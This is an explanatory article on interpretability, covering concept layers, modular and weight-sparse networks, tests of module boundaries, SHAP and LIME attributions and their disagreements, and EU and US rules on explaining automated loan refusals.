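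Atlas labels passages of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, and a label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage. Training therefore combines the concept's scores *k*₁, *k*₂, … for the hidden tokens in a passage into the probability that it occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)(1 − *k*₃)…

Three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give a combined score of 0.92. One high-scoring token is enough to make the combined score high, so the network has to learn for itself which words express the concept.

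The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible word. It splits the transformer's result *h* into three parts:

*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The final step is linear, so the score for any word is also a sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. Suppose "sports" contributes 2.7 to the score for "goal", the other named concepts 0.1, the unnamed concepts 0.8 and the residual 0.4. The score is 4.0, and removing "sports" at this step lowers it to exactly 1.3.

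The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so they would still add up if someone shuffled all 33,000 concept names. The explanation is useful only if the names are accurate and the named concepts account for most of the score. Training encourages this by penalizing wrong concept scores and by randomly discarding the residual, so that the network can't depend on it.

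Madsen and colleagues tested the names by showing people the words most typical of a concept and asking them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50, while two kinds of decoy averaged 2.72 and 2.08. Atlas's names therefore describe the words well. But the test can't rule out leakage, because a concept whose typical words are all about sport may still carry information about gender.

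Madsen and colleagues tested how the concept layer affects performance by training models with and without it, using amounts of computation that varied about a thousandfold. The models with the layer performed slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale, and the larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. These paired experiments are good evidence that models can be made interpretable in this way with little loss of performance. Steerling-8B also came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, though that comparison can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of less training.

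This kind of understanding is also limited. A user can learn that "sports" raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer decided that the text was about sport. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. Their design adds one readable boundary near the end of an otherwise ordinary network.

### Penalizing connections between groups of neurons

Other designers have tried to create boundaries inside the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ways to train networks whose neurons fall into groups with few connections between them, and reported little loss of accuracy in simple networks. In *Seeing is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark gave each neuron a position and penalized longer connections more heavily, an idea taken from the brain, where long connections use more resources. This produced visibly modular networks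 for many simple tasks.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked whether such modules make a network easier to understand. They divided the neurons on each side of a layer into groups and measured the share of the squared weights that stays within groups:

*C* = (sum of *w*² within groups) / (sum of all *w*²)

If a layer has weights of 3 and 3 within its two groups and 1 and 1 between them, *C* is 18/20, or 0.9. If all four weights are equal, *C* is 0.5. Because the weights are squared, one large connection between groups lowers *C* more than several small ones with the same total. When a clustering program divided an ordinary image network into two groups, *C* was only about 0.6, so the groups were barely more separate than random ones. Golechha and colleagues then rewarded both correct answers and a high *C* during training.

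Golechha and colleagues tested the modules produced by their training method in two ways. They switched off one module to see whether the network needed it, and switched off all the others to see whether that module could do a job alone. In a network that sorted photographs into ten classes, one of four modules was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. However, an ordinary network divided into four groups also showed specialisation by class, so such specialisation is not in itself evidence that modular training worked.

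The method did make circuits smaller. On average, the circuits for each class had 61% more weights in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so the missing connections can't account for the difference, and the rest of the network must have reorganised.

The results for language models were less encouraging. In a version of GPT-2 trained to be modular, no module working alone could handle 80% of the test examples. A modular version of Gemma, a small Google model, performed worse than the ordinary version on chemistry questions, and its modules hardly specialised by topic. One possible reason is that the penalty separated neurons only in the MLP layers, while the attention layers could still mix information from all the groups. Golechha and colleagues suggest they may have looked for modules at the wrong scale.

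Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, show how strictly modules may have to be separated. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The correct output depended on both digits, but the only information each module needed about the other's digit was whether it was odd or even. The obvious division of labour was for each module to recognise its own digit and pass that information to the other.

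If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the modules that are present, a standard measure of modularity for this network is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

The maximum modularity (*Q*) is 0.5, when the modules have no connections to each other. With 10% of the possible connections between them, *Q* is 0.41, which most researchers would consider highly modular. But the modules specialised only weakly at such levels, and specialisation rose sharply only when *Q* was close to its maximum. Ten percent is about 62 connections in each direction, far more than a module needs to pass on whether a digit is odd or even.

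Modules also specialised more when they received separate inputs, when the two digits were unrelated, and when the network had few spare neurons or connections. If both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both by itself. These networks are tiny, but they show that dividing a network into modules doesn't guarantee that each module will do a different task.

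### Networks whose weights are mostly zero

A more radical approach is to remove nearly all the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero, keeping fewer as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, which discourages superposition.

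They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

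The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. Deleting these nodes from the full model made it much worse at the task.

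Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. To decide whether a list in the code needed one closing bracket or two, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and checked whether the average was high enough. If a list opens two brackets within ten tokens, the average is 0.2, but if the list continues to 100 tokens, the average falls to 0.02 and the model may add only one closing bracket. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the full model made this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too, so the explanation had revealed a weakness without trial and error.

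Sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Today's chips are built for multiplying full tables of numbers and save little time when zeros are scattered through them. Removing more weights from a network of fixed total size also makes it worse at predicting text. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

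That limit still holds, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November. Since the original experiments, progress has come in explaining models in finer detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

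Gao and colleagues don't expect to build leading models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the special training as a "downside of our approach" that the team accepts because it gives clean circuits. One alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A sparse model could therefore help explain an ordinary one on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as refusing harmful requests.

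Mixture-of-experts models use a form of sparsity that requires less computation. A small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. Developers adopted this design to save computation, but *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that many experts do jobs that people can name, such as completing abbreviations in genetics. An expert may still mix several features, so its name is only a rough summary of what it does.

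### A circuit that explains the wrong model

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments with simple stories and checked whether the pruned circuits were the ones the models used. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than ordinary models, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so pruning had evidently built the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

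Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by looking up the gender of the first name. If the sentence has one boy and one girl, it can also choose the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned using only sentences with one boy and one girl, then tried sentences with two boys or two girls. The full model was right 81% of the time on these, so it must mostly have used the first method. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, which means they used the second.

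These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also show why small size and good performance are poor goals on their own, since a program that searches only for those may find a neat explanation that doesn't match the actual model.

### Descriptions that must add up to the whole

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for explanations. Under this standard, a person must be able to describe each part separately, combine the descriptions according to how the parts are connected, and get the behaviour of the whole. The parts can interact, provided that the diagram of their connections shows how, so their effects don't have to add up as they do in Wimsatt's aggregative systems.

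Their framework separates a model's structure, meaning the parts and their connections, from the function that each part computes. If *r*(*f*) is the function computed by part *f*, a description based on the structure has to match a description based on the behaviour:

description of *f* = description of *r*(*f*)

This rules out labels given to parts without checking what they do, and accounts of behaviour that no part carries out. Gauderis and colleagues add that a description must be detailed enough to rebuild the part's function to within a chosen error *ε*. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" is accurate but fails this test.

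Suppose a network has two parts, the first of which doubles a number and the second of which adds 6. Someone who describes the first part as "adds 3" and the second as "doubles" will predict every output correctly, because 2(*x* + 3) = 2*x* + 6. But the description is wrong about both parts. For an input of 5, the first part produces 10, not the 8 that the description predicts. Anyone who relied on the description to repair or replace one part would break the network. Drori's circuits failed in a similar way.

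If the descriptions of all the parts are exact, combining them gives the exact behaviour of the whole. If they are approximate, their errors can grow when they are combined. For example, if the description of one part is wrong by 0.1 and the next part multiplies its input by 100, the result is wrong by 10. A designer therefore has to check how large the error is in each part and how much it grows as it passes through later parts.

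Many sets of descriptions can meet this standard, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest one that is accurate enough for the purpose. Without this preference, a node-by-node account of the 100,000-node decision tree would count as a good explanation. If a network's existing parts have no short descriptions, the framework lets researchers reorganise it into simpler parts without changing what it does. For example, a network that identifies animals and their colours might use the same neurons for both jobs, and researchers could rewrite it as two separate mechanisms. The proposal defines a good explanation, but finding such a rewriting for a large language model is still an unsolved problem.

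### Three kinds of understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues reach a similar goal from climate science, where modellers have sometimes traced errors to particular components. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs, such as how often a rain-forecasting network is right. Statistical understanding means knowing how inputs relate to outputs, such as that humidity over the sea has the most influence on the network's forecast for tomorrow. Component-level understanding means being able to name the part of the model responsible for a success or an error.

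Post hoc methods usually provide only statistical understanding. A developer who knows that a forecast depends too much on humidity still doesn't know which part of the network to repair. O'Loughlin and colleagues therefore recommend building networks with components whose functions are clear from the start, and they give two examples.

Beucler and colleagues designed network layers that enforce the conservation of energy. In a simple version, the network predicts all but one of the energy flows, and the layer calculates the last by subtraction. If 100 units enter a column of air and the network predicts that 60 and 25 leave by two routes, the layer assigns 15 to the third. Anyone can check this layer without studying the rest of the network, and if the total is ever wrong, they know to check this layer first. But the layer guarantees only the total. If the first flow is really 50 and the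 second prediction is right, the third flow should be 25. The layer still assigns it 15, and the two errors cancel in the total, as they do in a badly tuned climate model.

The other example concerns the shape of the Earth. A Fourier neural operator is a network that breaks a map into waves of different lengths and processes the waves. The standard version treats the map as flat, but points on a latitude-longitude grid get closer together towards the poles. At 80 degrees north, neighbouring points on the same line of latitude are only about a sixth as far apart as at the equator. Bonev and colleagues replaced the flat waves with waves that fit a sphere. A modeller who sees strange forecasts near the poles can then identify the specific component that is likely causing them and know what to replace it with.

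Both components work because physicists and geometers already knew what each one should do. This approach is harder to apply to a language model because nobody has an equation for honesty or good legal advice. However, researchers can sometimes understand a system's components after it has been built. O'Loughlin and colleagues also cite work by Bau and colleagues, who found groups of neurons in a finished image generator that controlled whether it drew trees or doors.

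### How to design a boundary and test it

These experiments suggest some design rules. The connections between modules should carry little more than the task requires, since Béna and Goodman's modules became less distinct in function when they had more connections than they needed. Modules are more likely to do different jobs if they receive different inputs and have little unused capacity. Each module should also produce an output that people can check against an independent measurement, as physicists can with an energy flow. If a model has a channel for everything its named parts leave out, its developers should report how much passes through that channel.

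Even a designer who follows these rules may divide a network in ways that don't match how it computes. Gauderis and colleagues point out that engineers choose a network's layers, which needn't match the steps of its calculation. The same is true of modules, experts and named concepts. Training adjusts a network to improve its final output, so it will tend to split a job between two modules or encode gender in a "sports" score if that helps.

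Developers can test a boundary between modules by first writing down what each module is for, then removing the modules one at a time and together. Suppose module A is meant to handle French and module B arithmetic. The table shows hypothetical scores on French questions, where guessing gives 10%.

| What the network does | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
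| A handles French alone | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A and B can each handle French | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | −80 points |
| French requires A and B together | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | +80 points |
| A and B each contribute half | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0 |

Only the top row has the boundary where the designer intended it. A developer who tests A by leaving only A on can't distinguish the top row from the second. One who only switches A off would miss its role in the second row, where B backs it up. The interaction effect isn't enough either, because it is also zero in the bottom row, where B does half of a job meant for A. Developers need all four scores, and they need to repeat the test on arithmetic.

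When a system has many modules, developers can test only a sample of the combinations. A commenter on Drori's article recommended removing random subsets of a network, or subsets that an opposing program picks to do the most damage. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so an explanation that omits them looks complete. Random subsets will often include only one of the two, and removing it changes the score and reveals the omission.

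How developers switch a module off also matters. Setting its activations to zero may put the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the module's job. Freezing the activations at their average usually disrupts the network less, and training the network with modules occasionally missing is better still. Madsen and colleagues' definition of interpretability requires an explanation to rely only on changes that training has prepared the model for. However, a network that often loses a module during training may learn to keep backups in the others, which is the case described in the second row of the table.

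Developers should also run every test on groups of neurons chosen without regard to the design, as Golechha and colleagues did, and on inputs that separate rival explanations, as Drori did with pairs of boys and pairs of girls. A boundary that passes these tests may still fail on an input nobody tried, as in the building where a sensor switched on a distant heater only below 9 degrees. A penalty weakens links across a boundary but can leave a few in place. Where a boundary matters for safety, a designer can permanently set the connections across it to zero and let the modules communicate only through a channel that people can read.

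## Choosing explanations that fit the system

Organisations already use many models that nobody designed to be readable, and they still have to tell applicants why they didn't get a loan or a job. Most rely on post hoc explanations. Attribution, a common kind, scores each input's contribution to the output, such as −30 for debt and +10 for income. With many of these methods, the scores add up to the difference between the output and some baseline, so readers will naturally assume that each input had its effect separately. That assumption is safe if the inputs don't interact, but it can fail even in very simple systems where they do.

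### Two rules with the same Shapley values

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used to rank the parts of a small network. Lloyd Shapley devised it as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players. In SHAP the players are the model's inputs. If a model has *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

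The sum covers every set *S* of inputs other than *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, so the score is the average change in output from adding *i* over all these orders.

According to *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only this formula meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, inputs with identical effects get equal scores, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and an input's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model.

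Suppose two inputs are both 1 and the baseline for each is 0. The formula then reduces to

*φ*₁ = ½[*v*(1) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(2)]

| Rule | *v*(none) | *v*(1) | *v*(2) | *v*(both) | Shapley values | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |

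Under the first rule, an input adds nothing if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. Under the second rule, the reverse is true, as with the two backup pumps. The input's average contribution is 0.5 under both rules.

The difference matters to a loan applicant. Suppose an output of 1 means refusal, and the inputs are high debt and a short work history. If the bank refuses only people with both problems, an applicant with both can get the loan by solving either one. If either problem is enough for a refusal, the applicant must solve both. The applicant can't tell which rule applies from a letter that lists "debt 50%, work history 50%".

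The scores also depend on the baseline. If the bank compares the applicant with someone who has high debt but a long work history, the baseline is 1 for debt and 0 for work history. Work history gets the whole score under "both are needed", and debt gets nothing. Both factors get zero under "either suffices", because the bank would refuse the other person too.

SHAP usually averages over a sample of other people instead of using one baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different samples can therefore produce different explanations for the same model and person. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with accepted ones, which suits an applicant's question, but it warns that scores that add up exactly account only for the chosen comparison. Its method also mixes two people's data without checking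 that the mixture is plausible, so it could produce a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

### Reporting interactions

Some methods score pairs or larger groups of inputs as well as single ones. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces these methods to a 1999 proposal whose scores no longer added up to the full output. The Shapley–Taylor index restored that property in 2019. For two inputs, each input's score is its effect when added alone to the baseline, and the pair's score is the interaction effect. "Both are needed" gets scores of 0, 0 and +1, while "either suffices" gets 1, 1 and −1, so a reader can now tell the two rules apart.

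*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that a negative interaction can mean either that two inputs are substitutes or that one switches the other off. For example, if a guarantor and large savings each add 1 to an applicant's score alone, and together also add 1, their interaction is −1. If a high income adds 1 but a recent bankruptcy cancels that benefit, the interaction between income and bankruptcy is also −1. An applicant who sees only the interaction can't tell these cases apart.

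Another option is to look for inputs whose values are enough to guarantee the output, an approach that *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. For "both are needed", the only such set is the pair, while for "either suffices", each input is enough by itself. Someone asking "why was I refused?" gets a more direct answer from such a set than from a percentage.

Like testing every combination of parts, calculating interactions takes much more work as the number of inputs grows. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations needed for an exact calculation, so 20 inputs require about a million and 40 require about a trillion. *TT-FSI* (2026) greatly reduces the memory needed for one interaction index, but its running time still roughly doubles with each input.

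A model's structure can make Shapley values easier to calculate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, but that a fast method exists for decision trees. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) presents a method that calculates values and interactions with a number of model runs that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, provided that a mathematically simple stand-in approximates the model well. Interactions therefore take the least computation when they follow a simple pattern, and a user who relies on the stand-in needs to know how closely it matches the model.

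### Local surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the outputs of another model. A local surrogate only has to match the original model near one case. LIME, a popular local surrogate method, makes many altered copies of one person's data, records the original model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. It usually gives more weight to the copies closest to the person's actual data. The formula's slopes serve as the explanation.

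For the two rules, the slopes depend on which copies the program uses:

| Cases used to fit the line | Both are needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, weighted equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

In the top row, the line is wrong by 0.25 for every combination, so a developer who checks the fit will see that something is missing. In the bottom row, the line fits all three cases perfectly, but the slopes for "either suffices" make it look as if neither input matters. Concluding that would repeat the technician's mistake with the backup pumps, because changing both inputs would reverse the output.

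A single curved relationship can cause the same problem. If a model gives its highest score to applicants with three credit cards and equally lower scores to those with two or four, a straight line fitted to these scores is flat. The number of cards then appears to have no effect, even though an applicant with three cards would get a lower score by adding or closing one. A straight line is useful when the output changes at a steady rate across the range of changes an applicant might make. A developer can test this by running the model on larger changes.

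### Why explanations of the same model disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one of them (84%) said they had often found that different methods disagreed about the same prediction. They cared less about the exact scores than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

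Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which scored single pixels, had almost no correlation with each other. The methods tended to disagree at least as much on a neural network as on a simpler model trained on the same table of data.

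In a separate survey from the same study, 14 practitioners said they met such disagreements at work. Seven resolved them with arbitrary personal rules, such as choosing the more recent method, and five didn't know how to resolve them. Together, these 12 make up 86% of the group. The group is too small for a general estimate, but the lack of an agreed procedure is clear.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities. In the "either suffices" case, for example, Shapley values of 0.5 and local slopes of 0 can both be correct. The paper recommends first checking that two methods use the same output, baseline and way of altering the inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) likewise traces disagreement to how methods replace missing inputs and handle interactions. It also looks for groups of cases in which explanations agree.

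*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that explanation methods can agree and still be wrong. The first two rules in the table of Shapley values show how this could happen. Methods that divide the output equally would all agree, but none would reveal the interaction.

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets and used SHAP to explain cases where all five gave the same answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, their rankings of the inputs by importance had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings from models built from decision trees were more similar to one another than to those from a linear model, which can't represent interactions between inputs.

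Two models predicted the same income levels for 200 people, but the explanations of their predictions differed. The main inputs were marital status, family relationship and occupation for one model, and education, sex and age for the other. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might investigate only the second model. Both explanations may be accurate, because the models agreed on these 200 people but not on everyone. An explanation of this kind describes a particular model, so a bank that chooses between equally accurate models also chooses which reasons its customers will receive.

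### One refused loan and three systems

Suppose an applicant earns 28,000 a year, owes 5,000 and has been in the same job for three years. The bank uses the seven-node decision tree described earlier, which requires people earning 30,000 or less to have held the same job for five years. A trace of the steps is the best explanation here, and Shapley values would add nothing useful. The bank refused the loan because the applicant's income was too low for one route and their time in the job too short for the other. They will qualify after two more years in the job, or once they earn more than 30,000, provided their debts stay at or below 20,000.

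If the bank uses a single neural network, a trace would be a long list of multiplications. The bank can instead look for a counterfactual, a change to the inputs that would reverse the decision. The table shows hypothetical scores for a network that approves applicants who score at least 600.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 560 |
| Earn 3,000 more | 585 |
| Pay off a credit card | 580 |
| Do both | 590 |

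Adding the two improvements gives 605, so an applicant whose letter listed them separately could think that doing both is enough. The actual score is 590 because the changes partly overlap. The bank can find this out by running the network once more, even if nobody understands how it works inside. The advice is reliable only while the network and the applicant's other circumstances stay the same.

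If the network has separate components for affordability and repayment history, and the boundary between them passes the tests for modules, the bank can also say which component caused the refusal. If the boundary fails those tests, attributing the refusal to one component would be misleading. The bank then has to rely on statistical regularities and stress tests, for example by checking thousands of invented applicants for cases where a pay rise leads to a refusal.

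Such tests give only limited assurance. If the true rate of these reversals is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 3,000 tests without a reversal, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. There could still be up to about 1,000 reversals in a million applications. The estimate also covers only applicants like those in the tests.

Now suppose the system combines several models. One reads the applicant's bank statements, another company's model calculates a credit score, and a third makes the decision. The first model records a monthly income of 1,300 instead of 2,300. An employee can correct the figure and rerun the later models, as Nushi and colleagues did with image captions. If the system now approves the loan, the bank knows which component to repair. A component-by-component report works here because the models pass a few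 readable values in one direction.

It works less well if the models are AI agents that discuss the case and can see one another's earlier decisions. Correcting one agent's message may change what all the others write, and repeated runs may end differently. If the same documents lead to approval in 40 of 100 runs, the refusal was partly due to chance, and a list of reasons would not show this. The bank should test the whole system, keep every message, and rerun a fixed set of cases after each update. It also needs to monitor real decisions, because applicants and other companies' models will change.

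Someone also has to hold the records needed to explain a decision. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a 2026 article written with Ana Jankov, points out that the organisation that must give the explanation often lacks the evidence to do so. A case that Italy's data protection authority decided in October 2026 involved a similar division of roles. According to Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*, the applicant used a portal to request a loan sold under one company's brand but issued by another. She had to know who had made the decision and who held her file before she could challenge the refusal.

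### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The organisation must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

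The original start date, given in Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, was 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't change Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is also unchanged. The right therefore formally applies already, but the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before December 2027.

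Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already does. Under that directive, borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and for a person to intervene and review the decision. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

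A judgment under the EU's data protection law gives the best indication of what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. As SmarterArticles recounts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Handing over the algorithm or listing every calculation would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

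A complex system can meet part of this standard. The court didn't ask for a full trace, and a bank can find and check a counterfactual without understanding a network's internal workings. It is harder to show which principles were "actually" applied. An attribution or surrogate that merely resembles the model's behaviour may not describe the principles it applied to this person, and a bank whose agents reach different results on each run may have no stable principles to report. In such cases, the safest way to comply is to make the decision with a simpler model, which, as Rudin argued, is often almost as accurate on tabular data.

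US law gives people no general right to an explanation, but lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator said in 2022 and 2023 that a model's complexity did not excuse lenders from this duty. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. A Colorado law requiring explanations of important automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

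### Whether people need mechanisms at all

Górski objects to giving customers explanations of how a model works. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, so that they can challenge the decision or do something about it. They don't expect a description of which neurons fired during the trial. In studies Górski cites, lawyers were unsure how to interpret highlights of the passages that had most influenced a model. Telling an applicant that they would have got the loan if they were five years younger gives them an accurate counterfactual that they can't act on, whereas advice to cancel a credit card might help.

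This is a good argument about what to put in the letter, but the reasons given must also be the ones that affected the decision. Suppose a bank gives an applicant the lawful and sensible reason that their debts are too high, when the network's decision depended mainly on their postcode. The applicant pays off the debts and is refused again, while possible discrimination by neighbourhood stays hidden. The bank or a regulator must therefore test whether changing the factor cited as the reason changes the result, even if the customer never sees the test.

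Górski's position is stronger if an employee reviews each refusal afresh and decides on the stated grounds, because those grounds then determine the outcome. But the employee has to be willing to overrule the model. Górski describes how Dutch authorities relied on automated risk assessments in childcare benefit cases simply because "computer said so", which contributed to discrimination against families. A bank can check whether its reviewers do the same by reversing the model's recommendation in some test cases and counting how often they notice.
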